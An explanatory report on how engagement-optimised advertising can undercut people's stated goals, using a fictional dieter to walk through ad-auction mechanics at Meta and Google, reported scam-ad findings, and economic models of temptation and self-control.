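# Engagement-optimised advertising and users' stated goals: self-control, persuasion and manipulation

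## How can an advertisement work against what a person says they want?

In engagement-optimised advertising, a computer system chooses advertisements for each viewer to increase responses such as clicks, viewing time or purchases. Social networks, search engines, shopping sites and delivery apps all carry it. The system learns to predict these responses from past behaviour, which often differs from what people say they intend to do. Someone who has sworn off betting may see odds on Saturday's match, and someone trying to drink less may see a discount on gin. Such advertisements can work against a viewer's stated goal even if they contain nothing false and nobody planned that effect.

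Suppose Ruth decides to cut out sugar. She tells two friends, sets the goal in a food-tracking app, and asks a chatbot for a week of meals without added sugar. At ten on Thursday night, she sees an ad on her phone for almond croissants delivered in twenty minutes. The ad appears then because she has ordered at that hour before. She orders two. On Friday morning she is annoyed with herself and still means to cut out sugar. This can happen even if nobody at the bakery or the delivery firm knows about her goal.

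Ruth is fictional, but most of her evening is plausible. *Rethinking public health in the digital food era*, an article on online food retail, describes delivery platforms whose algorithms keep recommending items a customer has bought before. *Digital marketing techniques within online food retail platforms*, a research review, cites studies that found delivery and grocery firms using algorithms to track customers and make predictions about them.

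In 2022 two Australian health bodies, the Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education (FARE) and VicHealth, surveyed people in roughly Ruth's position. FARE's *Experiences with online marketing of alcohol, gambling and unhealthy food* (2023) reports the answers of 220 adults who were cutting down on at least one of those products, or had already done so and were trying to keep it up. For 206 of them, the products included unhealthy food. About 83% of the whole group agreed that online marketing made cutting down harder, and one woman said she always saw food ads in the evening or at weekends. These answers show that real people share Ruth's complaint, but the sample probably leans towards people with a grievance, since the organisers recruited partly through their own networks. A respondent's sense that ads make dieting harder is also weaker evidence than a record of what she ate.

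### What she says, what she buys and what is good for her

A stated goal is what a person has told a system or other people about how they want to act. Ruth's is to eat no sugar. A revealed preference, a term from economics, is what an observer infers a person wants from what they chose, clicked or bought. By this standard, Ruth wants croissants at ten at night. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her, and neither what she says she wants nor her order history is enough to determine that.

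In the simplest case, Ruth's doctor has warned her about her blood sugar, so her goal and her welfare line up and the purchase goes against both. But suppose she has a history of eating too little, and the sugar ban is the start of a relapse. Now the croissant may be better for her than the resolution. Or suppose she buys a "detox" tea from the same app. Buying the tea is consistent with her stated goal, but it does nothing for her health. So an ad can defeat a person's stated goal without leaving her worse off, and can be bad for her even when it respects that goal.

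*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party to show how an observer can go wrong by inferring what people want directly from what they do. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. (If the bowl had held salad, the refill would probably have been welcome.) The host means well, as does the company in the paper's model of media feeds, which aims only at its users' wellbeing but still makes them worse off because it mistakes consumption for preference. Advertising doesn't start from that aim, since the bakery pays for the ad in order to sell croissants, whatever Ruth would prefer on reflection.

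An advertising system can even treat a person's stated goal as evidence that they want the opposite. According to FARE's *Data-driven marketing of harmful and addictive products* (2025), marketing systems can take a search for help with drinking as a sign of interest in alcohol. The charity gives the example of a fictional 47-year-old man who searches for "how to drink less" and is labelled "intends to buy alcohol". The label is accurate as a prediction, since he drinks most days and has his beer delivered, but it leaves out his wish to drink less.

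University of Queensland's *Facebook ads targeting people at risk of harm under scrutiny* (2024) summarises a small pilot study that provides real examples. Researchers used a phone app to collect a week of the ads shown to eleven people who had experienced, or were at risk of, alcohol or gambling addiction. Facebook had given one woman who was trying to drink less 25 alcohol-related interest tags, and 123 alcohol companies had shared data about her with the platform. FARE, which helped fund the study, puts the number of participants at ten and also describes a man who had been trying to gamble less for a year. Almost two thirds of the ads the researchers captured from his Facebook were for gambling. The sample is too small to show how common this is. The tags also don't prove that Facebook had any record that people wanted to stop, because past drinking and betting could have been enough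 to produce them.

### Temptation, persuasion and manipulation

Targeted advertising uses data about particular people, places or moments to direct ads at them. A bakery that pays to reach adults within two miles of its shop is using targeted advertising. With engagement-optimised advertising, the bakery can leave more of that choice to the system, which uses past responses to predict who is likely to buy and when. Ruth's ad is both targeted and engagement-optimised. FARE describes moment-based targeting, in which advertisers time an ad for when people are most likely to buy on impulse.

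Temptation is the immediate pull of an option, as distinct from the value the person sees in it on reflection. At ten at night, Ruth feels a strong pull towards the croissant but doesn't see much value in it. Weakness of will, or akrasia, is acting against one's own judgement of what it is best to do. If Ruth feels the pull and scrolls on, she has been tempted but not weak-willed. She can also break her resolution without being weak-willed. If a friend turns up in tears and Ruth decides that tonight croissants matter more than the diet, she has revised her judgement and acted on it. Models of self-control differ over what happens at the moment somebody gives in.

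Rational persuasion means influencing people by giving them reasons or evidence they can assess. A bakery attempts this when it publishes its recipe and points out that the croissant has less sugar than Ruth's breakfast yoghurt. Coercion uses force, or a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, and a phone ad can rarely do either. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable.

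The definition of manipulation is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as everyday examples, then reviews several rival accounts of what they have in common. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power used to get people to do what they were not at first inclined to do, and concedes that it is hard to distinguish from persuasion and coercion. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter that reviews past attempts at a definition, raises the suspicion that none will capture it. Whether Ruth's ad manipulates her depends on the account one adopts, so it is better to describe what the ad does before deciding whether to call it manipulation.

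### Four things an ad can do to Ruth

An advertisement may simply be unwanted. Ruth has no garden, so when an ad for garden furniture interrupts a video, she skips it, slightly annoyed at losing a few seconds. Much of the hostility to advertising is annoyance of this kind, which is easy to mistake for something more serious. In FARE's survey, about 93% of people cutting down on unhealthy food wanted to see fewer ads for it, or none, but on its own this shows only that they dislike the ads.

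An ad deceives Ruth when it works by giving her a false belief. If the bakery advertises its croissants as sugar-free and they are full of sugar, she breaks her resolution to avoid it while believing that she is keeping it. Her will has not failed, and she will stop ordering once she learns the truth about the recipe.

Accurate information would not help her resist the ten o'clock ad, because she already has it. She knows that the croissants are real, what is in them, and that they will arrive in twenty minutes. The ad shows her a picture of pastry and a button at an hour when she has given in before, and she acts against an aim that she held on Thursday afternoon and holds on Friday morning. We call this the tempting ad, and it is the central case in the rest of this report.

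Advertising may also change the goal itself. Suppose that after three months of ads presenting treats as self-care, Ruth drops her goal of giving up sugar. She now orders croissants without regret, and what she buys no longer conflicts with what she says she wants. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described something similar in 1958. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he likened the target of advertising to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. The same entry cites two replies. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy, and Michael Phillips argued in 1997, from a large body of empirical evidence, that its critics vastly overestimate its power over consumers. Many changes of goal are also innocent. If a nutritionist convinces Ruth that a little sugar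 will do her no harm, her goal changes too, but for reasons she can check.

Asking her on Friday morning is a rough way to tell these cases apart. "They said there was no sugar in it" suggests deception, and "I knew, and I wish I hadn't" suggests temptation. If she shrugs and says she has given up on the diet, something has changed her aim, though it may not have been the ad. Answers will not always fit just one case. One respondent to FARE's survey, who struggled with alcohol and had struggled with gambling, wrote that "the constant bombardment with the marketing is wearing down my resilience". That describes repeated temptation, which may start to weaken the aim itself.

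### Williams and the faulty GPS

James Williams, who worked at Google for over ten years, made an early and forceful version of the complaint that Ruth might bring. In his later Oxford doctoral thesis, *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy* (2017), he argued that designers increasingly exploit psychological biases to move people towards goals that "may or may not align with our own". He wrote less cautiously in his book for general readers, *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018).

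Williams thinks that if technology is for anything, it is for helping people achieve the goals they would regret on their deathbeds not having achieved, such as learning the piano or spending more time with their families. Companies, however, judge their products by other measures, such as time on site, number of clicks and number of ads viewed. Nobody wakes up wanting to spend as much time as possible on social media, so a product that does well by these measures may be leading its users towards something they never wanted. Williams compares it to a satnav that takes the driver to the wrong side of town. Any reasonable driver would return the device, yet people put up with the same fault in the systems that steer their attention.

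He traces the fault to advertising. Once the internet let advertisers measure each person's response, their measures became standard for websites and apps generally, and competition for attention then pushed designers to favour people's impulses over their intentions. As a remedy, he proposes that advertising support people's "reflectively endorsed tasks and goals". A chart in the book sorts persuasive technologies by how well their goals match the user's and how tightly they constrain the user. It places "Tempt" where the match is poor and the constraint moderate, which is about where Ruth's ad belongs.

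Williams avoids basing his case on manipulation or addiction. The standard definition of manipulation, as he understands it, seems to him to describe most design. Addiction has a strict clinical threshold, and he worries that companies would be glad to have it serve as the moral threshold too. This is an advantage of his approach, because Ruth can object that the thing on her phone works against what she wants even though she is not addicted to croissants and nobody has lied to her.

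The satnav comparison fits the food-tracking app and the chatbot better than it fits the bakery. A driver types in a destination, and the device exists to get them there. Ruth did something similar when she told the app and the chatbot her goal, so if either sent her pastry ads, it would be fair to call it faulty. She gave the bakery no such goal, and it openly exists to sell croissants. The claim that it must also serve her goals needs a further argument about what sellers owe to people whose resolutions they may not know about.

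A company that counts clicks still serves people's goals well when they click on what they value. Kleinberg and colleagues show in their model that more engagement can leave users better or worse off, depending on the content. Only evidence can show how often it leaves them worse off. Williams declines to weigh the benefits of these technologies against their harms because he thinks doing so would concede that it is acceptable for them to be adversarial at all. He compares demanding randomised trials to asking for proof that an advancing army has bullets in its guns. This comparison works only if one already accepts that the technologies are adversarial. To judge Ruth's ad, somebody would at least need to find out whether she would have ordered the croissants without it.

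## How does an advertising system learn what a person will respond to?

An advertising system learns what people respond to by showing them ads, recording what they do next and adjusting its predictions. Whenever it has space to show someone an ad, it runs an ad auction, an automatic contest that weights advertisers' bids by the predicted chance of a response. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publish descriptions of their auctions, but not the figures an outsider would need to check a particular result. Suppose Ruth was on Instagram when the croissants appeared.

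### What the system has to go on

By ten o'clock on Thursday, Meta already has a long record of what Ruth has done. According to Instagram's help page on machine learning in advertising, Meta's predictions may draw on activity on and off its services. Meta can therefore use an order placed in a delivery firm's own app if the firm shares it.

Meta trains its most advanced advertising model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), on people's responses to ordinary posts as well as ads, along with attributes such as age and location (Meta, 2025). GEM can process thousands of events from each person's history. Watching a video about folding butter into dough may affect which ads Ruth sees, even though nobody was selling anything in it.

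An advertising system has only milliseconds to choose an ad, which is too little time to reread thousands of events for every candidate. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how the company splits the work between two models. The first runs in the background and condenses each person's history into a set of numbers, without reference to any particular ad. When a slot opens, a second, faster model combines those numbers with fresh signals and the details of each candidate ad. It can weight past actions differently for each ad, so last month's pastry order might count for a lot when the ad is for a croissant and very little when it is for a garden chair. Meta also found that histories mixing views, clicks and purchases gave better results than histories of one kind of action.

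An advertising system can also learn when a person is likely to respond. When ranking search ads, Google considers the time of the search, the person's location and their type of device, among other things. Google's *Smart Bidding*, which covers automated bids, adds remarketing lists, which are lists of people who have dealt with the advertiser before. Because time of day is one of the inputs, a system can pick up Ruth's ten o'clock habit without anyone at the bakery noticing it.

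### Who picks the audience

The bakery can still pick its own audience, for example by uploading its customers' email addresses. Increasingly, though, advertisers name the result they want, which for the bakery is orders. According to Meta's *Bidding*, a guide for software developers, the advertiser sets a goal for the system to pursue and chooses what to pay for, such as showings, clicks or particular actions.

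Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, describes the limits an advertiser can still set. The system must follow the advertiser's choices of location, language, minimum age and excluded customers, but it may search beyond the others. For example, an advertiser can enter an age range of 25 to 35 but cannot impose a maximum age below 65. For new ads, the software either turns this feature on by default or requires the advertiser to choose, and advertisers can switch it off to do their own targeting. According to Meta's *Advantage custom audience*, a separate setting that loosens how strictly the system follows an advertiser's own customer lists is also on by default for the campaigns that support it.

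Google has a similar feature and turns it on automatically. According to Google's *About optimized targeting*, the system builds a profile of "what a converter looks like", where a converter is someone who does what the advertiser is paying for. It updates the profile from live results, such as what recent buyers had been searching for. The system treats the advertiser's own choice of audience as a hint. In one of Google's examples, a rafting company targets travelling families, but the system finds that people interested in white water respond better and stops showing the ad to the "traveling families" group.

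PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (2026) reports that Meta's Advantage+ campaigns, which use these tools, were bringing in more than $75 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026. That is nearly a third of the company's advertising revenue at that quarter's pace. The figure covers automated budgets and placements as well as audiences, so it doesn't show how many advertisers have stopped choosing whom to reach.

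For Ruth, the change means that no one has to decide that people who buy sweet things late at night would make good customers. The bakery supplies a picture, a delivery area and a budget, and if those people are the ones who order, the system will find them.

### The auction at ten o'clock

Meta ranks the ads competing for Ruth's attention by what it calls total value. Instagram's help page names three ingredients: the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that the viewer will take the action the advertiser wants, and a score for the quality of the ad. It doesn't give an equation. Guides for advertisers commonly do, and Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?* has the usual version:

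total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

Suppose two ads are competing to be shown to Ruth. (All the numbers here are invented.) A bakery bids $2 for an order, and the system predicts a 3% chance that Ruth will order, so each showing is worth 6 cents. An evening cookery class bids $5 for a booking, but the predicted chance is only 0.8%, so each showing is worth 4 cents. If the two ads have equal quality scores, the bakery's ad wins, although the cookery school bid more than twice as much. The class would win only if its quality score were worth over 2 cents more per showing than the bakery's.

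The bakery may never have entered the $2 figure itself. Jon Loomer (2025), who advises advertisers on Meta's tools, says Meta now usually sets bids automatically, at whatever level it needs to win suitable auctions. Advertisers can still impose limits.

At 3%, the system predicts that Ruth will almost certainly not order. She could keep her resolution on 97 nights out of 100 and still see the croissants every night, because no other advertiser's offer is worth more.

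The estimated action rate predicts what Ruth will do after seeing the ad, which is different from how much the ad influences her. Her 3% includes the chance that she would have ordered croissants on Thursday anyway. A system can therefore be very good at finding people who are about to give in while doing little to make them give in. Measuring the ad's effect takes an experiment in which some people, chosen at random, don't see it.

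Google's search auction follows a similar pattern, but it starts from words the person has typed. Google's *The ad auction* uses the example of a search for "pizza delivery". The system gathers ads whose keywords match the phrase, removes those that are ineligible or fall below a minimum standard, and ranks the rest using a combination of bids, quality and context. For display ads, which appear on other websites, advertisers can choose to pay only when they get the result they want, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

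Meta has since started to change how it makes its predictions. In July 2026 its chief financial officer, Susan Li, announced a system named Meta Generative Recommender. According to PPC Land, Li said that Meta had stopped "scoring every possible ad individually" and was using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to predict the best ad for each person. The equation is therefore a simplification, and probably a looser one than it was a year ago. Meta still judges success by clicks and conversions, which are completed actions such as purchases. Li credited other recent improvements, in GEM and in the models that interpret users' behaviour, with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. These gains indicate that more people are buying, but they don't measure how many were later pleased with their purchase.

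### What one order changes

When Ruth orders the croissants, the delivery firm reports the sale. The order is added to her own history and becomes another example from which the models learn about people in general. Meta continuously retrains its largest advertising models and transfers what they learn to hundreds of smaller models that serve particular parts of its apps. Meta gives the example of using responses to video ads on Instagram to improve predictions on Facebook. An order that began in one app can therefore affect what Ruth sees in another.

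In a simplified example, suppose the 3% came from a hundred earlier showings of the ad to Ruth at about this hour, three of which led to orders. Thursday's order makes it four in 101, or just under 4%. At the same $2 bid, the croissant ad is now worth about $79 per thousand showings. The cookery class ad is still worth $40, so the bakery's lead has grown from $20 to $39. Real models are more complex and compare Ruth with millions of other people, so one order might change her estimate by much less, though normally in the same direction.

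Each time Ruth scrolls past the croissant ad, the system slightly lowers its estimate of how likely she is to order. In the toy version, she would have to ignore the ad 100 more times after Thursday's order before the cookery class could overtake it, up from 51 before the order. The system records the same thing, a showing without an order, whether she wanted the croissants badly and held out or was looking at the cat.

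Meanwhile, the system isn't showing her the cookery class, so it gets no new evidence about whether she would book it. Engineers know this problem well, and a system can reserve some showings for ads that look less promising. Without such trials, an ad can keep an early lead simply because the system hasn't tested the alternatives enough.

### Why nobody has to intend it

This result follows from Ruth's past orders, the bakery's bid and a rule that favours the ad with the highest expected value. Nobody has to want her to break her diet, or even know that she is on one. Meta's engineers want accurate predictions and may never have thought about pastry ads.

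A stated goal can affect this ranking only if the system collects it and gives it weight. If the food-tracking app shares nothing with Meta, her goal plays no part at all. (Had the chatbot that planned her meals also carried ads, the goal might have reached an ad system directly.)

Collecting Ruth's goal would not be enough to help her. Suppose the system learns that she is cutting out sugar and treats this like any other signal that may help predict orders. If people who say this tend to buy fewer pastries, the 3% estimate for her will drop and the croissants may lose the auction. But people who say they are giving something up have often been having a lot of it. If they buy more pastries than average, telling the system about the diet will bring her more croissant ads. FARE's fictional drinker is in the same position, because his search for help marked him as a likely buyer of alcohol.

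For Ruth's declared goal to count in her favour, the system would have to rank the ad lower for conflicting with it, whatever the goal predicts about her purchases. In the worked example, a penalty of a little over $20 per thousand showings would have given the slot to the cookery class before Thursday's order. After the order, the penalty would have to be nearly twice as large. The basic equation has no such penalty, though changing what the system aims for could add one.

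### People who clicked on scams

The same loop operates on ads much worse than Ruth's, according to internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on 6 November 2025. People who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, according to the documents, because the personalisation system tries to match ads to users' interests. In a December 2024 document, Meta estimated that about 15 billion ads showing clear signs of fraud appeared on its platforms each day. It also projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that included illegal online casinos.

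Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in eighteen months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Cavaglieri's *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* quotes a similar statement that the company sent to the British consumer group Which?. Neither statement, as published, disputes the point about people who click.

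The dispute has since reached the courts. Meta has argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (quoted in MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). In a newer case, Rhode Island accuses the company of helping to create scam ads as well as profiting from them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026).

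The detail about clicking is the important one for Ruth's case. A person who clicks on a fake investment offer has shown that they are open to such offers, and the system treats this as an interest and shows them more. The company's own staff recorded this pattern, which makes it better evidence than a user's complaint about seeing a lot of similar ads, but the article doesn't say how many more scam ads these people see. Scam ads also work by deceiving people, whereas Ruth knows what is in a croissant, so the comparison with her case is only that the system treats clicks as signs of interest.

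### What holds the tendency back

According to the same documents, Meta's auction takes account of suspected fraud as well as bids and responses. Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charges suspected scammers more to win an auction, a policy the documents call "penalty bids". Stone said the aim was to make these advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the change found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Meta can therefore push an ad down the ranking even when people would click on it. A document from February 2025 barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, although Stone said this was not a hard limit.

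Viewers can also push back by hiding an ad on Instagram, which uses the reactions of people who view or hide an ad to score its quality. Instagram also marks ads down for sensational language and for baiting people into clicking. These measures work best against ads that annoy a lot of people. The bakery's ad is honest and attractive, and most of the people who see it aren't on a diet, so it could score very well. Ruth objects that the ad doesn't fit her plans, and a general quality score doesn't measure that.

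When Google decides whether a search ad is good enough to appear, it considers, among other things, whether the ad's expected click-through rate (the share of viewers likely to click) is high enough. An ad that many people find hard to resist would do well on this measure.

A firm loses money on customers who return the goods or cancel after a week, so it may prefer fewer, more profitable sales. Google lets advertisers set its automated bidding to aim at the total value of conversions instead of their number. A meal-kit company that earns nothing until the third box might use this to avoid people who sign up on impulse. But customers who keep buying may still regret their purchases. If Ruth gives in every Thursday for two years and regrets it each time, she is worth far more to the bakery than someone who happily buys a single birthday cake.

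The platform also has to consider how ads affect people's later responses. Advertising accounted for $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a*, 2026), so the company would suffer if people learned to ignore its ads. *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2025) summarises Google's experiments on this risk, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang published in 2015. The experimenters gave randomly chosen users a different mix of ads and compared their clicking over time with that of a control group. People who had clicked on disappointing ads became less likely to click on ads in future, an effect known as "ad blindness". Good ads made people more likely to click in future.

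Khosravi and colleagues turn this into a model. The chance of a click is the ad's basic appeal, *r*, multiplied by the user's current willingness to click on ads at all, *q*. After each showing, *q* moves part of the way towards a level, *b*, that depends on the ad:

new *q* = (1 − λ) × old *q* + λ × *b*

Here λ sets how quickly people's willingness changes. Suppose a misleading ad has a basic appeal of 5% but would eventually lower willingness from 1 to 0.4, while an honest ad has an appeal of 3% and leaves willingness at 1. (These figures are also invented.) If λ is 0.1, the misleading ad gets more clicks at first, but after eleven showings its rate has dropped below the honest ad's 3%, and it continues to fall towards 2%. A platform that looks far enough ahead will choose the honest ad. Khosravi and colleagues also prove that standard learning methods, which aim to match the single best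 ad, can keep falling short of the best possible schedule at a steady rate, so the platform has to design its system to account for long-term effects.

This gives companies a commercial reason to keep out ads that disappoint people, but it protects Ruth much less, because her croissants arrived in twenty minutes and were delicious. In the model, her annoyance on Friday matters to the platform only if it makes her less likely to click next time, which it may not, since she has ordered at that hour before.

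## Do clicks and purchases show what a person wants?

Revealed preference implies that Ruth wanted Thursday's croissants more than she wanted to give up sugar. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) point out in *Recommendation and Temptation* that this kind of inference assumes that a person ranks her options on a single scale and always picks the top one. Traditional recommendation systems are built on both assumptions. Economists have proposed several models of self-control that drop at least one of them, and these models differ on what Ruth's order shows and on how an ad affects her when she doesn't order.

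### The cake looks different on the day

Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that a person abandons an earlier plan when the time comes to act. Robert Strotz drew economists' attention to such reversals in the 1950s. David Laibson later gave present bias a simple mathematical form. In its simplest version, a person counts whatever happens now at full value and cuts the value of everything later by the same fraction, such as a half. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin studied what changes when people foresee their own reversals.

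Suppose a slice of cake would give Ruth 6 units of pleasure as she eats it and do her 8 units of harm afterwards, and that she gives anything in the future half weight. On Wednesday, she considers having the cake on Thursday. Both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she halves both, and the cake scores 3 − 4 = −1. She decides against it. On Thursday, the cake is in front of her, so she counts the pleasure in full and halves only the harm. The cake now scores 6 − 4 = +2, and she eats it, although she has learned nothing new about it since Wednesday.

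When planning ahead, Ruth would choose the cake only if its later harm to her were below 6, but on the spot she takes it whenever the harm is below 12. A seller who sees her buy it can infer that the harm is below 12, but can't tell whether she would have chosen the cake in advance or ruled it out.

If Ruth is present-biased, an ad can succeed just by reaching her when she can have the cake almost at once, even if it doesn't raise her opinion of the cake. An ad on Wednesday for cake on Thursday would fail, and so would a ten o'clock ad for next-day delivery. The twenty-minute delivery is therefore a large part of the temptation.

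Present bias can also lead people to buy too much of what is good for them. If Ruth counts future effort and benefits at half their value, an exercise class that takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 8 units of benefit later is worth −3 + 4 = +1 to her in advance, but −6 + 4 = −2 on the day. She might pay for ten classes in January and attend none, and an advertising system would record her as a keen buyer of exercise classes.

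O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they expect to stick to their plans and sophisticated if they foresee that they won't. On Wednesday, a naive Ruth sees no need to do anything about Thursday, while a sophisticated Ruth would give up as much as 1 unit to keep the cake out of reach, perhaps by deleting the delivery app.

### Documentaries, vegetables and lunch

Customers of Quickflix, an Australian rental firm, listed the DVDs they wanted, received them by post and kept them as long as they liked. They chose films for the list ahead of time, then decided on the night which one to watch. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006. They used volunteers' ratings of 500 films to place the whole catalogue on a scale from films people feel they should watch to films they want to watch.

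Customers held on to the worthier films for longer. The researchers estimate that the same person would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers rented two films one after the other, they returned the second before the first 13.3% of the time if the first was the worthier of the two, and 11.3% of the time if it wasn't.

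The gap is small, and people usually returned the films in the order they had chosen them. Only about 55% of individual customers tended to keep worthy films longer, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers considered whether people kept these films longer because they liked and rewatched them, but the worthier films were less popular. The delay also shrank as customers gained experience, which would be odd if keeping worthy films longer had been the best way to use the service.

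The same team found a similar pattern in more than a million orders that customers placed with a North American online grocer in 2005 (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2010, *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*). In general, the further ahead of delivery a customer completed an order, the less she spent and the larger the share she spent on vegetables and other "should" foods. Orders for the next day and for two days ahead didn't follow this pattern. The researchers acknowledge that people may also plan ahead in calmer weeks and eat better in those weeks for other reasons.

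An experiment can deal with this problem by imposing the delay. In one study in *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating*, researchers made some customers of a staff cafeteria order lunch well in advance. The calories in their orders fell by about 5%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. At a university, lunches ordered in advance had about 100 (10%) fewer calories than lunches ordered for eating immediately.

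Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger ran field experiments with home grocery deliveries for *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*. They first offered about 400 customers ten free foods from a set of twenty, according to Popular Science's *Pre-ordering groceries could lead to healthier choices*. People's advance choices differed substantially from those they made on the spot. When the researchers offered to hold people to their advance choices, about half accepted, but those whose choices shifted most were less likely to accept. The people most tempted by an ad may therefore be the least likely to ask for protection from it.

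These studies concern films and food orders, and none tested an ad. They support the idea that delay changes what people choose, which a well-timed ad could exploit, but they don't show how often ads do so.

### The planner and the doer

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981 that people behave as if two selves shared control of them. The planner cares about the long run, while the doer cares about immediate pleasure and has more influence over what the person does. In Ruth's case, the planner set the goal in the food-tracking app and the doer tapped on the croissants. An advertising system trained on taps will learn a lot about what the doer wants and very little about what the planner wants.

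The names make the planner sound like the better judge. But if Ruth's diet is the start of a relapse into eating too little, the planner is putting her in danger. Whether a plan deserves more authority than an impulse is a moral question outside the scope of the model.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a similar split to explain how a feed can hold people for longer while doing them less good. They call the impulsive part of a person system 1 and the forward-looking part system 2, and they judge the user's benefit by system 2's standards alone. After each post there is a probability, *q*, that the user still wants more on reflection. There is also a probability, *p*, that the post is so moreish that she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. A post she wants is worth *v* to her on average, and a post she no longer wants is worth nothing. Either way, it takes up time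 that would have been worth *W* to her elsewhere. For someone who uses the feed at all, the averages are:

posts viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the posts she wants and the second covers those she views after she has had enough.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. Ruth wants five posts on average and gains 1 unit from each. If nothing in the feed is moreish, she views those five, for a benefit of 5. If *p* rises to 0.75, she views three more that she doesn't want, so the platform records eight posts while her benefit falls to 2. When *p* reaches five-sixths, she views ten posts and gains nothing overall. If *p* rises any further, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops visiting and her engagement drops from ten posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues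 prove that when a platform changes only how moreish its content is, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero benefit.

Now suppose the platform makes its posts interesting for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.9 and nothing is moreish. Ruth again views ten posts, but her benefit is 10. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by the length of her visits.

A feed can be moreish, or hard to stop watching, because its videos are good. If value and moreishness rise together, the user's benefit can grow with engagement for a while before it falls. Even then, she gets no benefit at the most engaging setting.

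The model covers posts but not ads. It also assumes that Ruth can estimate how much a visit will benefit her. If she underestimates how long she will stay, she may keep coming back even though the visits leave her worse off. Quitting is a weaker safeguard against ads, because Ruth uses Instagram to see her friends' posts. She would have a reason to leave only if the croissant ads harmed her more than all of those posts benefited her.

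### What it costs to say no

Present bias harms Ruth only when she gives in to temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, argue that resisting temptation can also leave a person worse off. They imagine someone who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but by lunchtime craves a hamburger. If both are on the menu, she may still order the vegetarian dish, but she would have been better off in a restaurant that didn't serve hamburgers.

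In their model, every option has a value, which is how the person ranks it when she can commit herself in advance, and a pull. She chooses the option with the highest total of the two. Her welfare depends on the whole menu:

welfare = highest (value + pull) on the menu − highest pull on the menu

Suppose a salad has a value of 9 and a pull of 2, while a pastry has a value of 1 and a pull of 9. If only the salad is available, Ruth's welfare is 11 − 2 = 9. If both are available, she still eats the salad, because its total of 11 exceeds the pastry's 10. But the strongest pull on the menu is now 9, so her welfare is 11 − 9 = 2. She eats the same lunch but is 7 units worse off because resisting the pastry takes self-control.

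On this account, an ad can harm someone who never clicks on it. If Ruth struggled to resist the croissants as she scrolled past, she would have been better off without the ad. She might pay to remove it even if she were certain of resisting, whereas someone whose only problem is present bias would then have no reason to pay.

Most of the harm can occur before the bakery makes a sale. Suppose better photography raises the pastry's pull from 9 to 9.9. Ruth still chooses the salad, but her welfare falls to 1.1. Once the pull passes 10, she orders the pastry, and her welfare settles at 1. Someone who saw only her purchases would notice one lapse but miss the much larger loss before it.

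The model needs some adjustment to cover ads. Ruth could have ordered croissants at any time, so they were already on her menu. The ad makes her worse off only if it brings them to mind or makes them more tempting, which seems likely but isn't part of the theory. Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that only the strongest temptation matters, so ten pastry ads would do no more harm than the most tempting one alone. They recognise that temptation might grow with the number of options, but leave this out to stay close to standard economic theory. The respondent to FARE's survey who felt worn down by "constant bombardment" was describing something closer to this cumulative effect.

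In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person is a single self whose preferences stay the same from morning to lunchtime. But Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, show that the same mathematics can also describe a conflict between a planner and a doer that itself makes her worse off, so the choice between the two models matters less than it might seem.

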